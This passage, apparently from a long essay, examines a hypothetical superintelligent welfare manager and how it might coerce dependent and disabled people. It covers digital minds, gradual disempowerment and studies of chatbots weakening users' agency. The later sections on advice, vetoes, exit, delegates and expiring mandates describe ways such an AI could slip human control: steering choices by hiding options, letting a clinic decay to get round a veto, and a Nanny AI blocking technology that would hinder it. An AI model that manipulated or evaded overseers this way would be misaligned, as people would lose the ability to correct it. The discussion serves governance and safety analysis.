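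The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that farmers make animals suffer because they want something from them, whereas a superintelligence would want nothing from people and so would have no reason to mistreat them. Even if it cared about people only slightly, it would give them very good lives with a tiny share of its resources. One commenter called this balance very fragile, since an AI that valued people a little less than some other use of the same matter would let them die out. A welfare manager is assumed to care about people, but it might also care about other things that compete with them.

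### When there is enough for two people

We can also test this argument with the model of A and B, in which B gets half as much welfare as A from the same resources. A manager that maximises total welfare gives A 80 of 100 units and B the other 20. With 10,000 units, it gives A 8,000 and B 2,000, so the split stays at four to one.

B's welfare rises from 2.2 to 22.4, and B might reasonably not mind the ratio. But the manager now has more to gain by pressuring B. If B is entitled to half the resources, getting B to settle for 2,000 units raises total welfare by 5.7, ten times the gain from the same pressure when there were 100 units to share.

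Now suppose that welfare cannot rise above 10. A reaches 10 with 100 units and B with 400, so 500 units satisfy both.

| Units to share | A's welfare, no ceiling | B's welfare, no ceiling | A's welfare, ceiling of 10 | B's welfare, ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 10 | 5 |
| 500 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 89.4 | 22.4 | 10 | 10 |

Under the ceiling, the manager fully satisfies A before B. With 125 units, A has all the resources A can use and B has 25. Every further unit goes to B, and from 500 units onwards the manager gains nothing by taking resources from B. A more severe disability raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. If B got a tenth as much welfare as A from the same resources, B would need 10,000 units to reach a welfare of 10.

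Whether abundance removes the reasons for coercion therefore depends largely on whether wants level off. *AI and the Economy* (2026) takes the standard economist's view that they are virtually unlimited. That seems right about wants in general but less so about care. Someone who has just had a bath doesn't want another, and someone with two healthy hips doesn't want a hip replacement. If wants don't level off, people could require the manager to guarantee everyone a sufficient level of welfare, such as 10. Keeping that promise to B takes 400 units, which is impossible with 100 and easy with 10,000. Without either a limit to wants or a guarantee, abundance makes B richer but still leaves the manager with a reason to pressure B.

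### What stays scarce

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists things that would still be scarce once machines could do most thinking, including energy, minerals, land, time and attention. Status would also stay scarce however rich everyone became, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people whose needs are met will compete harder for status and for things that are valuable because machines can't mass-produce them, such as live theatre and human company.

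Attention matters most to people who depend on others. A machine can wash an elderly woman, but it can't replace visits from her daughter, whose time is limited. If the mother fears losing those visits, she may still agree to things she doesn't want, which is the kind of pressure that worried Velleman about assisted dying. Abundance would help, though, because a daughter who isn't worn out by lifting and laundry may be much happier to visit.

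Rising land costs could undo part of the benefit of a guaranteed income. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper whose numbers all come from simulations, argues that cheap production doesn't by itself make people well off. When automation saves more resources than people use up by buying more of the cheaper goods, owners of scarce assets such as land can charge more. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair has an income of $40,000 and pays $12,000 of it in rent for a flat near her friends. If machines make her care free but everyone else can now spend more to live centrally, her rent might rise to $45,000. She would still have excellent care, but she couldn't afford to stay in her flat. How well people do depends on what they own as well as on their income, so she would be safer with a share in the land than with a fixed payment.

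### New minds with claims of their own

A manager could also use spare resources to support digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that some such minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people do. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gained more from other people's sacrifices than they lost. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might be able to build one.

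Digital minds might get more welfare than humans from the same resources, for several reasons. They might need neither housing nor medicine. They could run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit many years of experience into one. Their designers could leave out boredom, which limits how much people enjoy anything that goes on for long. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would produce 120 times as much life. Nobody knows whether such minds would be conscious, and without consciousness they might have no welfare to compare with B's. But there are enough separate advantages that the argument would still hold if a few of them turned out to be impossible.

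Digital minds could also be easy to copy, which affects the two-person model more than anything else. Suppose there are 10,000 units to share but 1,000 claimants like A instead of one. A manager that maximises total welfare would give B about 2.5 units, fewer than the 20 B had when everyone was poor. A ceiling on each claimant's welfare wouldn't solve this, because a new claimant can always use what the satisfied ones don't need. Abundance removes the manager's reason to pressure B only if the number of claimants also stops growing.

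A guaranteed income has the same weakness. If digital minds with an equal right to it outnumbered people nine to one, a fund that had paid each person $40,000 would pay each claimant only $4,000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that equal payments could fall below what a human needs to survive while being plenty for a digital mind. Giving equal weight to everyone's benefit would be no better for people, since most of the money would go where it supported the most life.

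*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes the paper for failing to separate two claims, that one digital mind could outweigh a person and that a great many together could. The difference matters for policy because, if the problem is numbers, people can limit copying without deciding that any mind counts for less. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring permits, or a deposit large enough to support each new mind. They argue that human societies would adopt similar rules if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. A manager responsible only for human welfare would have no reason to create digital minds, but people might, and once the minds existed, ignoring them would be hard to defend.

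Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the largest total welfare would lose almost nothing. If total wealth grew a millionfold, the human share would be a hundred times everything people have today. Like Adelstein's proposal to leave people the solar system, the compromise depends on the stronger side keeping its word, which Shulman and Bostrom regard as the harder problem. It also settles only what humans get as a group, so B could still get the smallest part of the human share.

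### Coercion that was never about cost

If people were coerced mainly because the alternatives cost too much, richer countries should already use less coercion. Psychiatric detention is a rough test of this. *Involuntary psychiatric treatment in Reggio Emilia* describes a comparison of 22 countries in which the rate of involuntary treatment ranged from under 15 per 100,000 people in Italy to over 280 in Austria. Both countries are rich, so something other than wealth must explain most of that gap. According to a summary by the National Elf Service, a website that explains health research, countries with higher incomes and more health spending detained slightly more people, and countries with more absolute poverty detained fewer. Minchin, Christiansen and colleagues (2024), in *Area-level factors associated with variation in involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation across England*, note that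 detentions are rising in many high-income countries.

These associations are weak, and they don't show that money causes detention. A poor country with few psychiatric beds can't detain many people in them, and families there may lock up relatives at home, where officials don't count them. The World Health Organization thinks coercion is especially overused where community services are underdeveloped, so a country that spent its wealth on those services might well detain fewer people. But the figures don't support the idea that coercion fades as countries get richer. Doctors detain people mainly because they fear that patients will harm themselves or others, and that fear doesn't depend on how much a psychiatric bed costs.

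Abundance could even increase this sort of coercion, because much of it is now too expensive to carry out. No council today can afford to have someone follow every confused old man around all day to stop him from going out in the cold, but a manager with unlimited machines could do this for everyone.

Free cures create a different pressure. Some Deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own language, and wouldn't want to hear. While treatment is expensive and imperfect, a woman who refuses it doesn't have to explain herself. If it were free, painless and certain to work, her employer might ask why he should keep providing an interpreter. If 95 of the 100 Deaf people in her town accepted the cure, she would also lose most of the people she signs with. She could feel that she had no real choice even if the manager never threatened her. The manager could help by keeping the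 interpreter available whatever she decided.

Other coercion aims to make people live properly. A manager that thought family ties were part of any good life might keep pushing the sheep farmer towards his brother even after the farmer became rich. Abundance would at least remove cost as a pretext. An official who wants to move a disabled man into an institution can now say that support at home costs too much. If that support were free, the official would have to admit to thinking that the man shouldn't live alone, and the man could argue with that.

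### People nobody needs

Abundance of this kind would also mean that hardly anyone's work mattered to the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and even a dictator has to worry about a revolt. If machines did all this work, a government could ignore its people at much less risk.

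Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but steadily lose influence over what happens. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

Their closest existing comparison is with states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, goes further and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, where most citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better example of the milder outcome. Norway is a partial counterexample because its citizens kept control of the oil money, but it was an established democracy before it found oil.

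One objection is that many disabled people have never had this kind of leverage. The man who can't get out of bed pays little tax and won't be joining the army, yet many states pay for his care. They do so partly out of sympathy and partly because most voters expect to grow old. But he also relies on people who do have leverage, such as relatives who work and vote, carers who can strike, and lawyers whom a court has to hear. In a fully automated economy, his protectors would be as dispensable as he is. The cuts in Arkansas suggest that life can be precarious for people with little leverage even while their protectors still have some.

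A manager that cares about people will look after them whether or not it needs them. People's leverage over the manager matters in case it stops caring or a small group gets control of it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated policing and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or even most of the elite, and take a larger share of what the country produces.

### Sharing the gains before anyone has them

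Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons for promising everyone a share in advance. The first is fairness, because a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk of building a superintelligence and so should get part of the benefit. The second is self-interest. Nobody yet knows who will control the wealth, and for most people a first fortune is worth far more than a second, so it makes sense for nearly everyone to agree now to share the wealth, as people insure their houses before a fire. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

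They also argue that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are at all generous matters more than how generous they are. Whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1% of its income or nothing could determine whether everyone else lives well. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

This argument is persuasive if whatever competes with people's needs can be satisfied, but digital minds could make it fail. Suppose a unit of resources spent on new minds always produces 1 unit of value by the manager's reckoning, and the first unit spent on B produces 0.9. The manager cares about B a great deal but would give B nothing, even if it became a trillion times richer. A small weight on B's welfare is therefore not enough. B needs a fixed entitlement that the manager must meet before it compares B's needs with anything else.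 Bostrom and colleagues ask for a guaranteed floor.

*Position* recommends that governments legislate for redistribution while they still have reasons to do so, and Norway's experience gives that some support. The insurance argument also depends on acting early, since whoever turns out to gain the most will no longer want to share. But a later government can still repeal such a law or stop defending it, as happened with the American rule on community care. Early promises would be safer if they gave people assets they owned, or if breaking the promises required the agreement of several powerful groups with different interests.

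An entitlement to money and care would protect B from pressure over costs. It wouldn't help the Deaf woman who is offered a free cure, because nobody is trying to save money on her. She needs a right to refuse the cure and keep the interpreter, which the manager could afford far more easily than any government can today.

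## Keeping decisions in human hands: advice, vetoes and exit

A right to refuse the cure would leave one decision with the Deaf woman. For larger decisions, people may have an option but not use it, or use it to no effect. Suppose the manager will close the valley's clinic unless the county council objects within ninety days. If the manager's last forty proposals worked well, the councillors may have stopped reading them. If they object after the nurses have found other jobs, the clinic will close anyway.

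People can also affect a result without acting. A manager that expects an objection might drop a plan before anyone sees it, so a council that never objects may have a great deal of control or none.

People can also value taking part in a decision whatever the result. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) calls this the experiential value of human involvement, and finds that it affects what people are willing to hand to an AI. A woman who enjoys planning her garden loses something if a machine does it for her, even if the machine's plan is better, but fewer people would miss planning the drains.

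### What relying on AI does to people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team counts a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

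Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software. Some users had Claude write all their romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. A few later told Claude they regretted sending them.

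The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice don't always go back and say so. Claude models rated the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard of agreement on a four-level scale.

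Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with disempowering potential, though less often when they showed signs of regretting what they had done. A manager that used approval to check whether it respected people's agency could therefore be badly misled. Among rated conversations, disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the model, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings changed.

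In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours that they think support agency. The average score ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting a user's unusual values. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values. They scored 59.5% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 17.8% for xAI's models.

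Newer models asked many more clarifying questions, but they weren't consistently better. Anthropic's scores for keeping social boundaries, such as declining to become a user's girlfriend, fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 to 12.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the study. Language models wrote the requests and graded the answers, and each test covered only one reply.

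The benchmark also depends on a debatable idea of agency. In the tests about important decisions, the user asks the model to decide, explains why, and says she will act on the answer. The model loses marks if it decides for her. Sturgeon and colleagues assume, sensibly, that present models shouldn't make such decisions after a single message. But refusing in order to protect her agency is also slightly paternalistic, and a superintelligence couldn't justify refusing by saying its advice was unreliable.

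Controlled experiments give better evidence about cause. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on twelve fraction problems, and some had an AI model that would give them the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone.

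The researchers' test for excluding weak participants may have exaggerated that gap, because someone who couldn't do fractions could pass it with the AI's help. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people in the final sample. The gap in correct answers shrank, with people given the AI solving 71% of problems and people without it solving 77%. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically reliable. People who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so the hints may not explain the difference.

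Participants earned the same whether or not they got the answers right, so they had little reason to persist. Still, a session of about fifteen minutes made people worse at working alone immediately afterwards. Nobody knows whether the effect would fade by the next day or build up over years.

AI can also change what people intend to do. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyses a randomised trial in which some people reflected on their careers with GPT-4o over four days while others wrote in an online journal. The trial ran first with students and then with a larger online sample. The people who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. The drop in commitment doesn't show whether the AI undermined good plans or helped people notice bad ones.

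### Whether a good tool takes agency away

*When Autonomy Breaks* imagines the whole human race under conservatorship. It argues that once people and institutions prefer a well-meaning AI's decisions to human ones, people lose skills such as critical thinking and caring for one another, which makes it even less sensible to rely on people. Joshua Krook, who wrote the paper, thinks no reward could make up for this loss of autonomy.

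He supports this with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of American slavery claimed slaves were content, and Krook replies that a captive can't be truly happy. He also quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's point is stronger because it explains how outsiders misread the people they control. But a superintelligence might not misread them. If it found that people under its care really were happy, Krook would have to say their lack of freedom was bad anyway, as republicans do when they object to domination.

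His claim that no reward could be enough also seems too strong. Most parents would let a machine choose their dinner and their job for life if that cured a child's leukaemia. Few real choices are that stark, and the hard question is usually how much control to give up for how much benefit.

The usual reply to Krook is that good tools extend agency. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation hasn't lost power over his life. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values.

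*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. The researchers interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most said that AI had made them more capable. A parent in Singapore had learned enough about autism services to judge the clinicians treating their son. People whose lives were unstable reported the largest gains. One business owner kept using a chatbot because she thought it had helped her so much overall, even though it had promised her an investor presentation and then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting.

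However, people who find chatbots useless don't use them daily, so the study was likely to find satisfied users. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that people who feel more capable may not have more real power or keep their abilities in the long run. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with institutions, and many felt unable to affect what AI would do to society.

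The reply is strongest for disabled people. A man who opens his front door by moving his eyes depends completely on a machine and has more control over his life because of it. His dependence becomes dangerous if someone else can switch the machine off, or if it starts letting in people he doesn't want and he can't stop it. By Sharma and colleagues' test, forgetting how to run a hospital or notice a misleading statistic would matter more than forgetting how to navigate by the stars, because the public would need the first two skills to take power back.

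### Advice only

The simplest way to keep decisions in human hands is to let the manager only give advice. People can then ignore it, and nobody has to take power back from it. But they will sometimes ignore good advice, and many people could die as a result.

People may also follow a manager's advice too readily. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported acting on an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. A manager could also control a decision by choosing which options people see. If it drew up 500 plans for the clinic and showed the council three, the councillors would make the final choice, but the manager would already have rejected 497. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly points out that a person who has the final say over whether to use an AI assistant's work doesn't necessarily control what the assistant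 does.

The council could write down what it wanted before hearing from the manager, and ask a rival system to argue against the manager's advice. In some experiments, people over-relied on AI less when the design made them examine its advice. These measures would help less against a superintelligence, because it could predict what the council would write and what the rival would say. They would still help people notice if the advice kept moving them away from what they had first wanted.

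For someone who can't speak, limiting the manager to advice keeps decisions in human hands, but usually not in his own. If the manager tells a care agency that he wants to move closer to his sister and the agency says no, people have made the decision, but against his wishes. He would need the manager's advice to go to someone outside the agency who could act on it.

### A mandate that ends

Another approach gives the manager real power for a fixed time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited system that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create a good Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. The abstract of *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes a system mildly more intelligent than people, with surveillance powers, that would delay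 the Singularity temporarily or permanently.

*GreaterWrong's Nanny AI* lists some of the features a Nanny AI would need, including reinterpreting its goals when people prompt it, preventing any technology that would hinder it, and handing control to another AI at a set time. Its mandate would then end without returning power to people. Preventing such technology could also stop people from building what they needed to make the Nanny leave on time. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of making a fully trustworthy superintelligence. If they are right, building a Nanny first would give people little extra time to solve those problems.

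More generally, William MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill adds that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. That makes sense if machines think thousands of times faster than people, since a great deal could then happen in 20 years.

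His example of success is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders signed interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements began after five years and took another four. Intelsat shows that temporary terms can make cooperation easier, but that replacing them can be slow even when people still know how to do the work.

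If nobody else can run the hospitals when a manager's mandate expires, the legislature will renew it however badly the manager has done. A county with five hospitals could avoid this by returning one to human managers each year in rotation, so that there were always people who knew how to do the job. But if the manager prevents 20 deaths a year at each hospital that human managers wouldn't, about 20 more people would die each year. The county would have to decide whether being able to dismiss the manager was worth those deaths, and it might reasonably start with a service where less is at stake, such as school buses.

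An expiry date has the advantage of taking effect without any action by people who can't speak or organise. The danger for them is the changeover. A woman who needs a carer every morning can't wait while two administrations argue about who employs him, so her care would have to continue automatically until the new administration had taken over.

### A veto

A veto lets people stop a decision that the manager has already made. It works better against actions than against neglect. A man can use a veto to block a plan to move him into an institution, but not to get a carer the manager has failed to send. If the council vetoed the closure of a clinic, the manager could still force it to close by not repairing the roof.

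Giving every person a veto over collective decisions would stop almost all of them. If each of 1,000 residents had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be about one in 23,000. A more practical arrangement would give individuals a veto over what happens to their own bodies and homes, and give a majority, or perhaps a third of the legislature, a veto over collective decisions. The one-third threshold would protect minorities better, but it would also let a minority block help that most people wanted.

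There may also be too many decisions to check. If the manager made 10,000 a day and 30 councillors divided them up, each working eight hours without a break, they would have less than a minute and a half per decision. They could restrict the veto to large or irreversible decisions, but the manager might then achieve the same result through many small ones. To prevent that, someone independent would have to group related decisions and assess their combined effect.

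If people have to speak up to veto a decision, a man who can't speak will be counted as agreeing. Requiring his clear consent before anything changes could leave him stuck somewhere he hates. It would be better to treat signs of distress as an objection that stops any non-urgent action until someone who knows him has looked into it. This would apply supported decision-making to the veto. The superintelligence could help interpret those signs but shouldn't make the final decision about what they meant, because it would be judging objections to its own plans.

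### Leaving

People could also protect themselves by leaving. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that no single society would be best for everybody. His "framework for utopia" lets people form communities with whatever rules they like, including strict ones, provided that members are free to go. One town might let the manager decide nearly everything, another might only ask its advice, and a third might have nothing to do with it. Nobody would have to convert anybody else to their view of the good life, and people could compare how the towns turned out.

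A right to leave isn't much use without somewhere to go. Suppose a man needs £150,000 of care a year and would pay £20,000 into the common fund of a town of 1,000 people. Letting him in would require each of the other members to pay £130 more a year, and Nozick's communities are allowed to turn applicants away. Generous towns would attract people who needed a lot of care, which would give each town a reason to be slightly less generous than its neighbours. He could leave more easily if funding for the remaining £130,000 a year followed him wherever he chose to live, and if he had the transport and help he needed to get there.

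Even with the money to leave, someone who can't speak may have to rely on the people he wants to get away from to tell others that he wants to go. Nozick recognised a related problem with children, who would somehow have to learn that other ways of life existed. Regular visits from outsiders would help in both cases, though some communities would see them as the interference they had formed to avoid.

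People who leave can also weaken the position of those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave a failing school or company, so it loses its most effective critics. If everyone able to move left a badly run town, the people in its nursing home would have fewer neighbours to complain on their behalf.

People can't escape the effects of some decisions by moving to another community. Everyone shares one climate, and an engineered virus would spread across community borders. Somebody also has to keep communities from attacking one another or imprisoning members who want to leave. Nozick gave this job to a central authority with limited powers. If a superintelligence had it, people would remain under its authority whichever community they joined.

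### A delegate for each person

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate. It would follow council and school board meetings, warn its owner about decisions that affect her, suggest how to vote, and claim benefits she had never got round to claiming. He credits Séb Krier of Google DeepMind with a similar idea.

Krier developed it in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), using the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people with clear rights could settle many disputes if bargaining were easy enough. Suppose using a noisy workshop at night is worth £40 to its owner and silence is worth £60 to the woman next door. If he is entitled to make the noise, she could pay him £50 to stop, and both would be better off. Arranging thousands of deals like this would take people too long, but AI delegates could do it in seconds.

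If she has only £10 to spare, however, the noise continues, even if it ruins her sleep. Delegates make bargaining easier but don't give anyone more to bargain with. The initial rights would therefore matter a great deal, and people would still have to settle them collectively.

Hall describes several ways present AI systems fail as political delegates. His group found that AI agents given repetitive work were more likely to voice Marxist grievances. He doesn't think they were rebelling, but a political delegate shouldn't change its outlook because its work is repetitive. In another experiment, small changes in the wording of shareholder proposals could reverse an AI's voting recommendations. When he asked a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and they achieved almost nothing else. A superintelligence should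 be able to build better delegates.

He also warns that companies own the agents, so a delegate might not press a complaint against the company that runs it. The same problem would arise if the welfare manager supplied everyone's delegates, because the manager would be negotiating with itself. People would need delegates from makers the manager didn't control, and some way to check whose instructions the delegates followed.

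A good delegate could do more for dependent people than any other arrangement. It could appeal against a cut in home care on the day it happened, whereas many people who lost care in Arkansas had to wait for a lawyer. But a woman with advanced dementia can't choose a delegate, instruct it or notice that it has stopped serving her. Someone else would have to do these things for her and be able to dismiss the delegate. That person shouldn't work for her care provider or for the manager. If she has nobody, a court could appoint someone, which would bring back some of the risks of guardianship.

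### General rules and the price of a private sphere

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could improve the conditions in which people live without steering their individual lives. He compared this to how courts follow precedent, partly so that people know what to expect and can plan for themselves, even when ignoring it would produce a better result in a particular case. A superintelligence might similarly make severe injuries rarer for everyone but leave a sheep farmer to settle his own quarrel with his brother.

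This wouldn't prevent all steering, because a machine that could predict how each rule would affect the farmer could choose the rules with him in mind. It also wouldn't suit everyone. The Arkansas formula was a general rule, and it failed people with cerebral palsy because it didn't account for their individual needs. People with unusual needs have more reason than most to want exceptions and to fear someone with the power to make them.

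Protecting a private sphere by rule can also lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative. Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), using two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a racy novel. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

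| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose the manager has to rank these outcomes and follows two rules. If two outcomes differ only in whether one person reads the book, that person's preference decides between them. If both people prefer one outcome to another, so does the manager. It can then reason as follows:

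1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
3. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it".

The ranking is circular, so whatever the manager picks, some other outcome beats it. A cleverer manager couldn't do better, because the two rules contradict each other. Sen showed that this can happen whenever at least two people each have the final say over at least one private matter, the manager respects unanimous preferences, and people may have any preferences.

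If Prude and Lewd each decide whether to read the book, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, although both would have preferred the reverse. Giving people a private sphere can therefore leave everyone with an outcome they like less, even when each person acts sensibly. The same happens in the public goods game, but here the remedy would interfere with what each of them reads.

One way out is to ignore nosy preferences, meaning those about other people's private business. Sen later suggested that people might hold such preferences without wanting them to count, and if Prude didn't want his preference about Lewd's reading to count, there would be no circle. But the manager would have to decide which preferences are nosy. A mother's wish that her adult son would stop drinking is about his life, but it is also one of the things she cares about most.

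In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed that people could also give up a right when insisting on it would leave them worse off. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes least. So Prude might agree to read it in return for Lewd's promise not to. Sen objected that someone would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages. A superintelligence could easily check this, which would make the deal enforceable, but the checking would remove the privacy that the right protected.

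Nozick's solution was to keep rights out of the ranking. Prude and Lewd each decide what to read, and society ranks only what remains for it to decide. This avoids the contradiction but can leave both of them with an outcome they like less than another. Accepting that loss seems right for books and most other private matters. The loss could be far greater if the choice were whether to have a vaccine during a deadly epidemic, although that choice would hardly be private. A man who can't use his hands needs more than Nozick's kind of right, since being free to read a book is worth little to him unless somebody has a duty to turn the pages.

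### A machine that aims at people's power

All these arrangements restrain a manager that aims at welfare. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose changing the manager's aim. Their AI would try to increase people's ability to pursue a wide range of possible goals, without assuming it knows which goals they have.

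Sturgeon and colleagues mention an earlier version of this idea in machine learning, a measure called empowerment, which captures how much an agent's actions affect the future states of its surroundings. Someone who can choose among four doors to four different places has 2 bits of empowerment, because it takes two yes-or-no choices to pick one of four. If all the doors lead to the same corridor, she has none, however many doors there are.

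Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by how likely she would be to achieve each of many goals if she had it, given the limits of her reasoning and how other people are likely to behave. In a simplified version, the machine squares these chances and adds them up. Squaring rewards reliability, so one goal she is certain to achieve adds 1 to her score, while two goals she has an even chance of achieving add only 0.5 in total. To combine people's scores, the machine divides one by each score, adds up the results and tries to make that total as small as possible, which gives much more weight to people with little power.

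Suppose there are only three goals: going to the beach, talking to a friend and choosing when to get up. A man who can't get out of bed without help has chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of achieving them, for a score of 1.07. His neighbour has a 0.9 chance of achieving each, for a score of 2.43. The machine can either provide an adapted van, which would raise the man's chance of getting to the beach to 0.9, or make all three goals certain for the neighbour.

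| | Man's score | Neighbour's score | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.07 | 2.43 | 1.35 |
| Adapted van | 1.87 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| Certainty for the neighbour | 1.07 | 3.00 | 1.27 |

The machine would provide the van, even though he may never want to go to the beach. It would also have a reason to do what people asked, since this would let them achieve more. It would have much less reason than a welfare maximiser to make people content with what they already had, because contentment wouldn't increase what they could achieve.

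Heitzig and Potham cautiously conclude that such an aim might be safer than aiming directly at welfare. They propose that the AI should maximise power "softly", without pushing the measure as high as it can go, because any formula is likely to leave something out. The measure depends heavily on which goals are on the list and how finely the AI divides them. If it counted fifty beaches as fifty goals, the van would look far more valuable than a device that let the man speak.

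A machine that aimed to increase people's power could also be paternalistic. Jean Truchon wanted help to die, which would have reduced his power to nothing, so the machine would have had a strong reason to refuse. It might also discourage a woman from entering a strict convent because she would give up most of her options, even if she wanted that life. To respect her, it would have to let people use their power to give some of it up, which the goal of increasing their power doesn't by itself require.

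The measure would be least helpful for a woman with advanced dementia. She might achieve hardly any of the goals on the list whatever the machine did. Because the measure gives so much weight to people with little power, the machine might spend enormous sums to raise her score slightly. She may need warmth, relief from pain and somebody to sit with her much more, so she would need a guarantee of care that didn't depend on how much power the care gave her.
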